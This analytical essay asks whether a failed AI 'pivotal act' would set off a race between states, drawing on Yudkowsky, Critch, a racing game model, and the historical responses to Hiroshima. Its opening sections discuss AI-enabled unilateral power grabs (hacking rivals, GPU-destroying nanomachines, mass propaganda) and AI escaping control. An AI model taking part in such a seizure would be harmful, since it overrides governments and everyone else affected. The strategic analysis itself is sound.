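# Would a Failed AI Power Grab Start a Race Between States? The Demonstration Effect of a Visible, Botched Operation

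## The claim that a failed attempt would prove what AI can do

A pivotal act is a single large action that would stop everyone else from building dangerous artificial intelligence. Proponents usually imagine that the first group to build a very powerful AI system would carry it out with that system's help. The term comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend, and mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

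The debate over pivotal acts has mostly been about whether anyone could carry one out and whether anyone should try. A failed attempt raises a further problem, because if outsiders expose the act, stop it, or find that it has only partly worked, governments survive to draw conclusions from it. They might conclude that AI can give one party power over all the others, and so hurry to get that power first and take over the companies that build AI. They might instead restrain AI, or change very little.

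### Why one group would act alone

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky argues that the leading developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not stay ahead for long. AGI is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods, he expects that two years after the leader becomes able to destroy the world, five other developers will be able to do it too. If the leader builds only a weak, safe system, a less careful company (his recurring example is Facebook's AI laboratory) builds the strong one some months later. If all the big developers hold back together, he thinks this only delays the danger, because smaller and smaller groups become able to build the strong system as hardware and software improve.

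Yudkowsky concludes that while only one or a few groups have AGI, they must use it for something strong enough to "flip the gameboard". His usual example is "burn all GPUs", the graphics processing units on which developers train and run most modern AI. A wiki entry titled *Pivotal act* gives a fuller wording, which it traces to his published discussion with the researcher Richard Ngo: "Build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs." He does not advocate doing this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of how much power the real act would take. He expects every act that would work to be outside what people are willing to discuss in mainstream politics, and he does not think anyone will find a gentle substitute. An AI that posted well-argued comments on social media might improve public debate, he writes, but it would not stop the next laboratory.

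An act on this scale requires something close to a decisive advantage, a lead in power large enough to impose one's will on all rivals. It also has to work more or less the first time. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs, "because people will notice". His point is that an AI could not learn the task by trial and error, and he does not discuss what the people who noticed would do next.

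The proposal has lost some support among its original backers. By 2026 MIRI was campaigning for a treaty to stop advanced AI development worldwide, and a commenter in *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, a forum discussion of Yudkowsky's list, judged its chances by how many technical experts it could persuade. Disappointment with governments can push people back towards pivotal acts. One commenter on *The AI Action Plan Has Good Marginal Proposals But Terrible Rhetoric*, a forum post about the US government's 2025 plan for AI, wrote that they would move substantially towards seeing such acts as the best path if a later Republican administration kept to a similar policy.

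### Critch's objection, and his alternative

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch objected to the idea that the first group to build a safe AGI should use it to shut down other AGI projects by force. He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that an unsafe project will probably appear if the world lets every project run. By force he means hacking rivals and wiping their data, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, generating mass media campaigns to get them closed by law, or threatening them. Such a threat is itself a demonstration, since the group shows its power and then bargains.

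Critch's main point is that intending to carry out a pivotal act does damage years before anyone has an AGI to do it with. A company with such a plan has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions stop trusting it, and as it grows, its own staff stop trusting one another. When the powerful system arrives, they feel pressure to use it quickly, before a competitor can defend itself or close them down. Rivals also learn of the plan when people change jobs. In a follow-up post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch says this makes other laboratories fearful and desperate to "get there first" with pivotal acts of their own. He adds that a chief executive would have reason to fear that his own developers might walk out with a copy of the system and use it against him.

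*Claim*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models the worry about racing as a simple game. Two equally capable developers each choose whether to hurry. Hurrying carries a probability *p* of catastrophe, which is worth −1 to both, while the status quo is worth 0. If no catastrophe follows, the first to build a friendly AI gets *u*₁ and the other gets *u*₂, which is smaller than *u*₁ but better than catastrophe. The winner immediately controls all other AI development, as it would after a successful pivotal act, so the developers run the risk only once.

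Suppose each side has an even chance of winning when both hurry. If B holds back, A gains by hurrying when (1 − *p*)*u*₁ − *p* is above zero, that is, when *u*₁ is larger than *p*/(1 − *p*). At a 20% chance of catastrophe, the prize need only be a quarter as large as the loss from catastrophe. If B hurries, A gets (1 − *p*)(*u*₁ + *u*₂)/2 − *p* by hurrying too and (1 − *p*)*u*₂ − *p* by holding back. Hurrying is always better in this case, because *u*₁ exceeds *u*₂ and A faces the same risk of catastrophe either way. A high *p* can make mutual restraint stable, but only as long as each side believes that the other is holding back.

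A failed pivotal act could change these numbers in ways that have opposite effects on the incentive to race. Onlookers might raise *p* after seeing an AI operation go wrong. They might also decide that coming second is far worse, and the prize for coming first far larger, than they had supposed. The game cannot show which revision would be bigger, but it suggests that fear alone would not produce restraint if each government thought the others were already racing.

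Critch's argument concerns companies, and applying it to states takes a further step. A company that fears a rival can try to outrun it or complain to a regulator. A government can also seize the company it fears, raid its data centres or bomb them, which gives it more ways to respond without racing.

Critch's alternative depends on showing people what AI can do. He expects a company on the way to AGI to develop other capabilities that surprise people. It can show these to neutral, influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible or had not found them worrying, and the outsiders can then help to bring in regulation. Critch wants humanity to have tools for disabling hardware in an emergency, for use against a runaway AI or a reckless state, but he does not want AI companies to plan to build them. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he calls the wider approach a pivotal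 process. Instead of one institution imposing a whole safeguard, several states and companies would each put part of it in place, for instance part of a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that could shut down machines running rogue AI.

Yudkowsky replied beneath that post that the process sounded mild only because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use on countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are scary. The reply fairly challenges the example, but it is less of a challenge to the idea of sharing the work, because states that build a safeguard together know who holds which part of it, unlike the victims of a secret operation.

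### One mechanism, two directions

Critch hopes that officials will regulate after a company shows them something startling, while people who worry about a failed pivotal act expect officials to respond to a startling event by racing. Both expect a demonstration to change minds where years of argument had not. The demonstration effect is this change in other people's beliefs and plans, caused by seeing what a technology can do, as distinct from the damage it does. If an AI-directed attack burns down a chip factory, the owner loses a factory, but every defence ministry that reads the news also learns that an AI system could find, reach and burn it.

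How officials respond may depend heavily on the setting where they see the capability. A company that invites regulators to watch a test has time to explain it and has shown some good faith. If a company is instead caught in the middle of an attack, officials learn that it has the capability and is willing to use it against them, so they may think about defence first and safety rules later, if at all.

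Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disagrees with Yudkowsky on much else, writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that even if a consensus formed about the risk from powerful AI, there would still be a good chance that the world responded "in a totally unproductive way". A demonstration can therefore convince officials and still lead them to do something useless.

The comments on Critch's original objection, headed *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, discuss the aftermath of an attack. (The heading comes from one commenter's idea of practising for an AI ban by first banning experiments that make pathogens more dangerous.) One commenter asked what the successful team was supposed to do after melting the GPUs. The commenter argued that every government would treat the team as an enemy, and that it would not survive unless it could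 defend itself militarily. Countries would rebuild the GPU factories in a more combative and "AI-race-encouraging" world. The commenter concluded that a real pivotal act needs an AI able to defeat every military on Earth, and then a team able to govern, or at least to persuade existing governments.

Another commenter answered that melting the GPUs once would not be a pivotal act, because a pivotal act must also prevent anyone from making more GPUs. They suggested AI-driven propaganda, which might not anger governments, or nanomachines that destroyed GPUs and were very hard to eradicate. The first commenter considered propaganda another way of becoming the world's government, and expected people to design chips that fell outside the nanomachines' definition of a GPU.

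The reply is correct by definition, since an operation that states can undo does not count as a pivotal act, but it does not resolve the worry. The people launching the operation cannot be sure beforehand that states will be unable to undo it. If they are wrong, the attempt fails in the way the first commenter describes, with rebuilt factories and hostile governments.

In the same comments, a participant whom Critch addresses as John argued that a unilateral act would be far easier than getting all the major governments to act together. Critch objected that John was considering the act but neglecting how the intention to carry it out would affect everyone beforehand. John granted that the intention would cause problems, but replied that aiming for a unilateral act still improves the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for other people's reactions to the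 plan. Even if John is right, most attempts could still fail. If governments had a one in ten thousand chance of agreeing on an effective stop, and a lone group had a one in a hundred chance of imposing one, the group's odds would be a hundred times better, but 99 of every 100 attempts would still fail. Whether trying is wise depends heavily on what those failures would do to the world, which neither Critch nor John estimated.

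### Three kinds of failure

Failed attempts would not all teach the same lesson, because witnesses would see different things.

An attempt might be exposed before the AI does anything, because an employee talks, an intelligence service reads the company's messages, or an auditor finds a system with no innocent purpose. Outsiders would then have good evidence of what the group intended but poor evidence of what its AI could have done, and sceptics could call the plan a fantasy. The obvious response would be for the government to treat it as a police matter, make arrests and perhaps seize the company. If it seized the company, it would also acquire the AI, and officials might start to wonder what else the AI could do.

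An attempt stopped midway leaves physical evidence, such as some chip factories burned and others intact, or an intrusion that spread through several companies before defenders cut it off. This is the most ambiguous case, because the same facts support concluding either that AI nearly gave one group control of the world or that ordinary defences are good enough. A malfunction would make the evidence even harder to interpret. A commenter in *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* argues that people might need months or years to understand deeply how GPU-burning nanomachines would behave, including whether they would attack only GPUs. A group in a hurry might launch them without that understanding. If the machines then did something nobody had ordered, onlookers could reasonably blame an AI that had escaped control. Governments that fear losing control of AI may act differently from governments that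 fear a rival who controls it well.

In the last kind of failure, the group carries out its attempt and the chips burn, but it cannot hold its position and states rebuild. This gives the strongest evidence of AI's power, because everyone has watched the operation work. The survivors also know that its effects wore off because the group could not prevent rebuilding. A government looking for a decisive advantage could see that as a flaw to correct next time.

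### From a chain of steps to five questions

The claim that a failed attempt would set off a race between states depends on five steps, each of which requires the one before it. People notice the event. They trace it to AI. Officials then raise their estimate of what AI can do, perhaps as far as believing it can confer a decisive advantage. They decide that the right response is more AI of their own. Finally, they do something they would not otherwise have done, and rival governments see it. Even if each step were 80% likely given the ones before it, all five would happen only about a third of the time.

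Since nobody has yet carried out a pivotal act, the evidence has to come from other events that changed what governments believed about a technology. The bombing of Hiroshima and the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik are the usual examples of a demonstration that started a race. Those who expect restraint look instead to warning shots, events that make an extreme danger plain without themselves being the catastrophe. Memory tends to tidy such events into simple stories of cause and effect, so it helps to put the same five questions to each of them:

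1. Was the event seen? The people who matter here are those who set policy. Something secret, or something known only to specialists, may change nothing for years.

2. Was it traced to the technology? Officials may blame a human enemy, an accident or poor security, and the technology itself then teaches them little. Mistaken attribution can have the same effects as correct attribution, so the test is what decision-makers believed at the time.

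3. Did it raise estimates of the technology's power? A frightening event can confirm what experts already thought. It can even lower their estimates, if the attack turns out to have been clumsy.

4. Did it argue for more of the technology or less? The hopeful and the worried part ways at this point. Officials can also draw both lessons at once, as when a government restricts private companies while enlarging its own programme.

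5. Did governments do anything they would not have done anyway? A budget may rise after an event because ministers had already planned the increase. For AI the actions to look for include a state race, in which governments speed up their programmes because they expect rivals to get there first, and nationalization, in which a state takes ownership of AI developers or direct command of their work. States can also control developers without owning them, through contracts, security rules, licences, equity stakes or emergency powers, an arrangement known as soft nationalization.

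The last question is the hardest to answer because it asks what would have happened without the event. The most useful evidence usually comes from comparing what officials had written down, funded or ordered before the event with what they did in the months after it.

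## The Soviet and American responses to Hiroshima

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and a second on Nagasaki three days later. By then Stalin's government had been looking into an atomic bomb for almost three years and had well-placed spies in the British and American projects, so it did not need Hiroshima to learn that a bomb was possible. The familiar account, in which the Soviet leadership saw what the weapon could do, raced to build one, and succeeded in August 1949, leaves out this earlier work. The orders that Soviet officials gave before and after Hiroshima show what the bombing did change.

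### The Soviet project before August 1945

Soviet physicists took up nuclear fission as soon as they heard of its discovery. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the Stanford historian describes calculations that Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton made between 1939 and 1941. They estimated that about 10 kilograms of uranium would be enough for a bomb, but Germany invaded in June 1941 before they could publish the figure. Officials had shown little interest. The chemist Nikolai Semenov urged the oil ministry in 1940 to speed up work on an atomic bomb and got practically no response, according to Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), a study for the United States Air Force Academy.

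The invasion stopped the research, and the next push came from spies. In July 1941 the MAUD committee of British physicists reported that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. The report reached Moscow that October. Holloway names the source as John Cairncross, one of five Cambridge graduates who spied for the Soviet Union from inside the British state. Nobody in Moscow acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentii Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, suspected the material was too good to be true. Shamberg writes that Stalin also dismissed the early reports as a trick to draw scarce resources away from the front.

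More reports came in, and in 1942 the physicist Georgii Flerov wrote to Stalin after noticing that American, British and German journals had stopped printing papers on fission. On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed a directive to find out whether a uranium bomb was feasible. In February 1943 the State Defense Committee (GKO), the small wartime cabinet he chaired, set up a project under the physicist Igor Kurchatov.

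Kurchatov took the job reluctantly because he doubted that a bomb could be ready in time to help in the war. He chose the lines of research and evaluated the stolen documents, usually without telling his colleagues where his ideas came from. After reading the MAUD report, he told the government that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. Late in 1944, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, began to supply information that Kurchatov's group could not have worked out alone. He reported that plutonium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, which rules out the simplest bomb design. The Soviet scientists could not have discovered this themselves because they had no plutonium. Fuchs also passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

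The organization that received these secrets was tiny. Kurchatov's laboratory had 74 employees in April 1944, 25 of them scientists, and the government had set a mining target of four tons of uranium salts a year. Work picked up after Beria took charge of the project at the end of 1944. In May 1945 he and Kurchatov asked Stalin for another 400 people for the laboratory, including support staff. Holloway estimates that the whole project then employed about 1,000 people or fewer, roughly as many as the German project. Also in May, a Soviet team that included Khariton went to Germany and found 100 tons of hidden uranium oxide, which Kurchatov thought saved a year on his first reactor.

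So the Soviet Union already had a growing project and much of a bomb design. It did not have a working reactor or plants to make plutonium or enriched uranium, and it did not know where most of its uranium would come from.

### Truman's hint at Potsdam

Soviet agents also warned Moscow that the Americans would test a bomb on 10 July, with an expected force of 5 kilotons, equal to 5,000 tons of high explosive. The test took place on 16 July. The Nagasaki bomb, which had the same design, exploded with a force of about 21 kilotons, according to *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified documents. Stalin probably saw the agents' estimate just before he left for the Allied conference at Potsdam, outside Berlin. If he believed it, he expected a weapon about a quarter as powerful as the real one.

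At Potsdam, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Pruitt points out that Truman never used the words "atomic" or "nuclear". Witnesses disagree about Stalin's reply. Truman remembered him saying that he hoped the Americans would use the weapon against Japan. The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, remembered only a "thank you", and Stalin's interpreter remembered a nod. Holloway is sure that Stalin knew what Truman meant, because Stalin had received briefings on the bomb and had signed papers expanding the Soviet project.

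Three Soviet officials who were at Potsdam (Georgy Zhukov, Vyacheslav Molotov and Andrei Gromyko) wrote in their memoirs that Stalin talked about speeding up the Soviet bomb project after Truman's hint, because the Americans would use the bomb to shape the peace. If they were right, he had drawn the main political conclusion before Hiroshima. But they published their accounts long afterwards, when they knew that the project had sped up. Stalin did not change the plan for the Soviet attack on Japan after the hint, although an early Japanese surrender would have deprived him of the territory and privileges in the Far East that the Allies had promised him for joining the war. He brought the attack forward by 48 hours only after Hiroshima.

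### Stalin's decision, 6 to 20 August

On the evening of 8 August, with Soviet troops already in Manchuria, Stalin received the American ambassador, Averell Harriman. The Open University's *How did the USSR react to the bombing of Hiroshima?* (2022) includes the American record of their talk. Stalin thought the bomb might give the Japanese the pretext they wanted to replace their government with one that could surrender. He said Soviet scientists had tried to make a bomb but had not succeeded, and considered it a very difficult problem. When Harriman suggested that the Allies might keep the invention and apply it to peaceful purposes, Stalin agreed, but said the secret would have to be well kept. Harriman mentioned the enormous installations the work had needed and a cost of over two billion dollars.

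The record is weak evidence of what Stalin privately thought. He had good reason to sound unimpressed, and he spoke as if the Soviet effort were over, although Kurchatov's laboratory was still at work and Beria had recently asked for more staff. But the record does show that two days after Hiroshima he had an official American statement of what the weapon cost to build.

Writers describing Stalin's private reaction usually quote him as saying that Hiroshima had shaken the whole world and destroyed the balance, often without giving a source. A 2007 blog post, *ヒロシマ。ベリヤの核開発* (roughly, "Hiroshima: Beria's nuclear development"), reproduces the remark in an English passage that places it the day after the bombing, at Stalin's dacha in Kuntsevo, in front of Beria and the scientists. Holloway's book places a similar remark at a mid-August meeting with Kurchatov and the munitions minister, Boris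 Vannikov. That version appears to come from an article in a Soviet magazine in 1970, 25 years after the event. The remark fits what Stalin did next and may well be authentic, but with two dates and no minutes it is weak evidence. The argument does not need it, because a signed order survives.

Stalin signed the order on 20 August 1945. *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945), which the Wilson Center has published in full in English, created a Special Committee of nine men, chaired by Beria, to supervise all work on atomic energy. The committee was responsible for research, searching for uranium at home and abroad, building a new industry to process it, and developing and producing an atomic bomb. Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa were its only scientists. Its other members included Georgy Malenkov, who ran the Communist Party's apparatus, and Nikolai Voznesensky, the head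 of the state planning agency, so that it could give orders to almost anyone in the country.

Stalin created the First Main Directorate to run the institutes, design bureaus and factories day to day. Vannikov gave up the munitions ministry to lead it. The committee had ten days to propose which existing organizations to transfer to the directorate.

The financial clauses freed the directorate from the usual limits on a Soviet ministry. The Special Committee decided how much money, labour and material the directorate needed, and the planners then entered the amounts under the heading "Special Expenditures of the GKO". The State Bank financed construction directly. The directorate did not have to register its staff with the financial authorities, and no outside body could interfere in its work or ask for information about it without the GKO's special permission.

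In the last clause Stalin told Beria to organize foreign intelligence on the uranium industry and atomic bombs, and gave him authority over every intelligence service working on the subject, including the army's. In September the committee added a bureau to translate and process what the spies sent. Soviet officials were also studying the bomb's effects. Yakov Malik, the Soviet ambassador in Tokyo, introduced eyewitness materials that his embassy's staff had gathered in the two ruined cities (Malik (1945), in *Clarifications on the Compilation [about the Atomic Bomb]*).

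### From the edict to the test of August 1949

In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and to spare no expense. The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and ruined the western part of the country, so every worker and every ton of steel for the bomb came at the cost of rebuilding. Official figures for 1951, which Holloway cites, put more than 600,000 people in the project:

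- about 200,000 mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany
- more than 100,000 prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union
- more than 200,000 in construction
- about 100,000 in the weapons laboratory, the plutonium and enrichment plants and similar sites

The total had grown roughly six-hundredfold in six years from Holloway's estimate of about 1,000 people in early 1945, and the laboratories and plants alone had grown about a hundredfold. The later figures come from two years after the first test, when the Soviet Union was also producing bombs and working on a hydrogen bomb, so they overstate how many people the first bomb required.

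The growth in spending is harder to measure. Holloway (2004), in a review of Arkadii Kruglov's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, points out that Stalin had put the spending under a special heading and that many of the building workers were prisoners. Harriman's figure of two billion dollars is only a rough guide to the size of the task, since the Soviet Union could copy some of the work but had to find and mine far more of its own uranium.

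Uranium was the first major obstacle. In August 1945 nobody in Moscow knew where enough of it would come from, and prospectors did not find large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany until 1946. Kurchatov's experimental reactor achieved the first Soviet chain reaction on 25 December 1946. Problems with the first plutonium production reactor closed it for a year. Kurchatov had promised a bomb in 1947, and Beria had to write to Stalin to explain the delay. To save time, Kurchatov and Khariton copied the American plutonium design that Fuchs had described.

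The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Soon afterwards, Beria asked a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 whether the two explosions had looked alike. The Soviet government did not announce the test, but an American detection system that had only just become ready picked up signs of it, and Truman made the news public three weeks later. Soviet leaders thought the bomb had come late, while many Americans were alarmed that it had come so early. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, advocates of an American hydrogen bomb then argued that the Soviet Union might be ahead in that field too, and in January 1950 Truman decided to go forward with it.

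### How much did Hiroshima change?

Holloway argues that the use of the bomb turned a modest research project into a crash programme. Documents from before and after Hiroshima support him. In May 1945 the two men most eager to expand the project asked for 400 more people. In August Stalin gave them a new branch of government and nearly unlimited resources. The intelligence that Soviet spies supplied between 1941 and July 1945, including the design of the bomb, had not led to a comparable expansion.

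Hiroshima can also be seen as a smaller shock. Stalin already knew that the Americans were building a bomb and that it would probably work, so he learned only how destructive it was and how much political weight it carried. An addition of 400 people was large for a laboratory that had employed 74 a year earlier, and the search for German uranium shows that the government was serious about the project before August. *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a review of Holloway's book, criticizes him for assuming that Stalin made every important decision himself. It credits Beria with directing atomic espionage from the beginning of the war and with first alerting Stalin to the Western plans early in 1942. Beria tended to take on new responsibilities, and he might have pushed for a much larger project even without Hiroshima.

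The end of the war also complicates the comparison. Germany had surrendered in May and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August, so Stalin could spare factories and managers he had needed a year earlier. After the war he invested heavily in rockets, radar and jet engines, although no single shock comparable to Hiroshima had prompted him to. He expected another great war in twenty or thirty years and wanted to be ready for it. On that evidence, he would almost certainly have expanded the atomic project even without Hiroshima. Holloway thinks that Stalin would have wanted a bomb in any case, and that Soviet physicists could have built one without spies, though more slowly.

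The hydrogen bomb provides something close to a second case. Fuchs gave Moscow information about American research on such a weapon in 1948, and the leadership set up two study groups in response. In the summer of 1949 the leading physicists told Beria that the weapon was probably possible and recommended going ahead, but he did nothing. Then Truman announced his decision to develop the weapon, and by the end of February 1950 Stalin had signed two decrees to start the Soviet work. In his covering letter, Beria admitted that the weapon would be difficult and expensive to build, but argued that the Soviet Union needed it because its enemy was going to have it. The comparison is imperfect, because the fission test had taken up Beria's attention in 1949 and was over by 1950. But the order of events was the same as in 1945, with secret knowledge that a weapon was feasible leading to research and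 a public American commitment leading to a programme.

The Soviet response to American tests depended less on the size of the explosion than on whether Soviet officials could properly observe it. In November 1952 the United States exploded a hydrogen device of about ten megatons, many hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Holloway once listed this test among the events that had made the Soviet effort more urgent, but in his 2018 interview he cited a newly released memorandum from 1953 in which Soviet officials were not certain that the explosion had been thermonuclear and gave no estimate of its force. They detected the American tests of spring 1954 by using aircraft to collect radioactive debris, and Soviet designers found a workable design for a hydrogen weapon of that kind soon afterwards.

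This evidence suggests that Hiroshima sped up the Soviet bomb but did not cause it. Stalin already had the facts but had not given them priority. The explosion showed him that the bomb worked, that it was more destructive than his agents had predicted, and that the Americans were willing to use it. Without Hiroshima, the Soviet Union would probably have tested a bomb some years after 1949, though nobody can say how many.

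Historians also disagree about what Stalin was afraid of. Shamberg thinks he felt exposed to American blackmail and even to a nuclear strike. Holloway thinks he saw no immediate danger of war, because the United States was sending its soldiers home. In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway says Stalin took the bombing as a message meant to make him more compliant in the settlement of Europe. He responded by becoming harder to deal with, because he believed one concession would bring demands for more. If Holloway is right, Stalin raced mainly to keep his bargaining power, and a promise that America would never attack would not have stopped him.

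### State ownership in the United States

American officials had also thought about the consequences before the bomb was ready. In a September 1944 memorandum in Burr's collection, the two leading science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned Secretary of War Henry Stimson about the limits of secrecy and the danger of an arms race. They wanted an international exchange of information, with inspection. Historians read the memorandum as an answer to President Roosevelt's belief that America and Britain could keep the bomb to themselves. Stimson wrote in his diary in May 1945 that the bomb would give the United States a "royal straight flush" in its dealings with Moscow. Both ideas became policy after the war.

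Announcing the bombing on 6 August 1945, Truman said that scientists would normally publish everything about such work, but that the government would not reveal the production methods or all the military uses. He said he would ask Congress for a commission to control the production and use of atomic power within the United States. War Department lawyers had already drafted a bill to create one in July. Many scientists opposed the bill, objecting that it gave the armed forces too much influence and threatened researchers with harsh penalties for breaching secrecy. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge, and a version of it became the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946.

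The Act gave the state more control of a technology than almost any other American law. In January 1947 a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the wartime project from the army. It became the sole owner of the country's fissionable material (enriched uranium and plutonium, which can sustain a nuclear explosion) and of all plants that could make it in significant amounts. Private companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to sell or move the ore once it was mined. Inventors could no longer patent anything useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and the government cancelled existing patents of that kind and paid compensation.

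Congress created a category of secret information called restricted data. It covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. The definition applied no matter who produced the information, so a physicist working alone could in principle write something that was secret from the moment of writing. The worst offences, committed with intent to injure the United States, could carry the death penalty. Congress tightened these clauses in 1946, after the Canadian government exposed a Soviet spy ring that had obtained atomic information.

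The US government already owned nearly everything important to making atomic bombs before Hiroshima, so the bombing did not by itself bring about state ownership. The army had paid for the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford during the war, and private firms ran them under contract. The new Atomic Energy Commission kept that arrangement, using contractors such as General Electric. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a wartime monopoly permanent and moved it into civilian hands without seizing a private industry, which is an important difference for anyone who cites the Act in support of nationalizing AI companies. In 1954 Congress loosened the monopoly by allowing private companies to own nuclear reactors under licence.

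Hiroshima made atomic energy legislation a public and urgent question in Washington. Some law was coming anyway, as the July draft shows, because officials could not have run a secret project of this size on wartime powers indefinitely. The public shock of the bomb and the spy scandal probably mattered more to how complete the government monopoly became.

The secrecy rules also cut off Britain, which had pooled its atomic research with the Americans during the war. Congress forbade exchanges with other countries, even about industrial uses of atomic energy, until it was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. In January 1947 British ministers decided to build their own bomb, and they tested it in October 1952. They would probably have wanted one anyway, but the American ban gave them another reason.

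### The Baruch Plan

While Congress was writing these rules, the American government was proposing to hand atomic energy to an international body. The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, separate from the later American body of the same name. In March, a group led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, published a plan for international control. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer contributed most of its technical thinking.

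The group did not believe that inspectors alone could enforce a ban on bombs, because a country with its own uranium mines and enrichment plants could always claim a peaceful purpose. It proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous activity, from the mines to the plants that made fissionable material, and leave only the safer work to individual countries. Any national enrichment plant would then break the agreement, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have warning and plants of their own.

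The financier Bernard Baruch, chosen by Truman, presented the American proposal on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added swift punishment for violators, and he insisted that no member of the UN Security Council should be able to veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones only after the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that reversed this order. All states would first promise not to make or use atomic weapons, and those that had any would destroy them within three months. A system of control would be set up later, and the Security Council veto would remain.

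Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to an international authority and give up its own project while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before it could check what was happening in Soviet laboratories. The veto dispute followed the same pattern, since in 1946 the Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes in the United Nations, and only the veto protected it from punishment by a majority.

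The timing also hurt the plan's chances. Holloway finds it striking that Moscow and Washington had no substantive talks about the bomb between Hiroshima and June 1946. They only arranged to set up the UN commission. By the time Baruch spoke, Stalin had been running a crash programme for ten months. In July the American armed forces exploded two more bombs in the Pacific, in front of invited foreign observers, two of them Soviet. Seven weeks after Baruch's speech, Truman signed the law that stopped Americans from sharing atomic information.

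Ten countries on the UN commission voted for the American plan on 30 December 1946 and none voted against it, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the vote had no practical effect without Soviet agreement. Kurchatov had started his reactor five days earlier. The talks continued into 1948, until the commission reported that it had reached a deadlock.

A better plan than Baruch's might also have failed. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged the Allies to approach Stalin before they used the bomb, hoping that a common danger could become a basis for cooperation, and the committee that advised Truman on the bomb eventually recommended telling Stalin about it. Holloway agreed with Bohr when he began his research, but came to think that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans told him. He thought a frank conversation at Potsdam might still have left less bitterness.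 Baruch's terms and American secrecy therefore contributed to the plan's failure, but Stalin's earlier decision to build a bomb probably mattered more.

### The five questions

Truman announced the bombing within hours, so the people whose reactions mattered soon knew about it. They also quickly recognized that an atomic bomb had caused the destruction. When the captured German physicist Werner Heisenberg heard the BBC's six o'clock news, he suspected that some amateur had fooled the Americans, but the nine o'clock bulletin convinced him and the other captured German scientists that the bomb was real. Stalin's government had less reason for doubt because it already had a description of the bomb.

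Hiroshima raised Soviet estimates of the atomic bomb's power, and of its political value most of all. The bomb was several times stronger than Soviet agents had forecast, and it appeared to have helped end a war. Yet Holloway says that Soviet military planners under Stalin treated fission bombs as larger versions of ordinary bombs, not as decisive weapons. A government can start racing for a weapon that it does not consider decisive if it believes that its rival considers it decisive.

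Governments concluded from Hiroshima both that they needed more nuclear technology and that it should be restricted. Stalin wanted a bomb at once. Truman wanted to keep the American bomb while offering to place all atomic energy under international control, and Congress wanted to keep atomic energy out of private and foreign hands. These policies undermined one another. Because the United States had a monopoly, its offer of cooperation looked to Moscow like a way of preserving it, and the Soviet programme gave Americans a reason to keep their bombs.

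Hiroshima probably led both governments to do things they would not otherwise have done, at least not so soon or on such a scale. The evidence is strongest for the Soviet edict of 20 August, because the modest request of May 1945 shows what the project's leaders had been planning. It is weaker for the Atomic Energy Act, which built on a wartime monopoly and an earlier draft.

Hiroshima differs from a failed pivotal act mainly in that it succeeded and was carried out by a state at war. Japan surrendered nine days later. Rival governments could copy a weapon that plainly worked, and Soviet scientists had the design. Those governments also knew who owned the bomb, so they could bargain with the owner or try to match it. After a botched AI operation, officials might argue for months about whether the system had failed or somebody had stopped it, and the people responsible might be company employees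 whom the police could arrest. Hiroshima was the milder provocation in one respect, though. The Americans had bombed Japan, and Stalin had to infer that the message was meant for him. Governments that survived an attempt to shut down every rival AI project would know that they had been among the targets.

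## The American response to Sputnik

Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, changed American policy without harming anyone. The Soviet Union launched it on 4 October 1957. It was an aluminium sphere of about 84 kilograms with a beeping radio transmitter. It had passed over the United States twice, unnoticed, before Radio Moscow announced it, according to *Sputnik Night*, part of NASA's history of its own origins. It fell out of orbit three months later.

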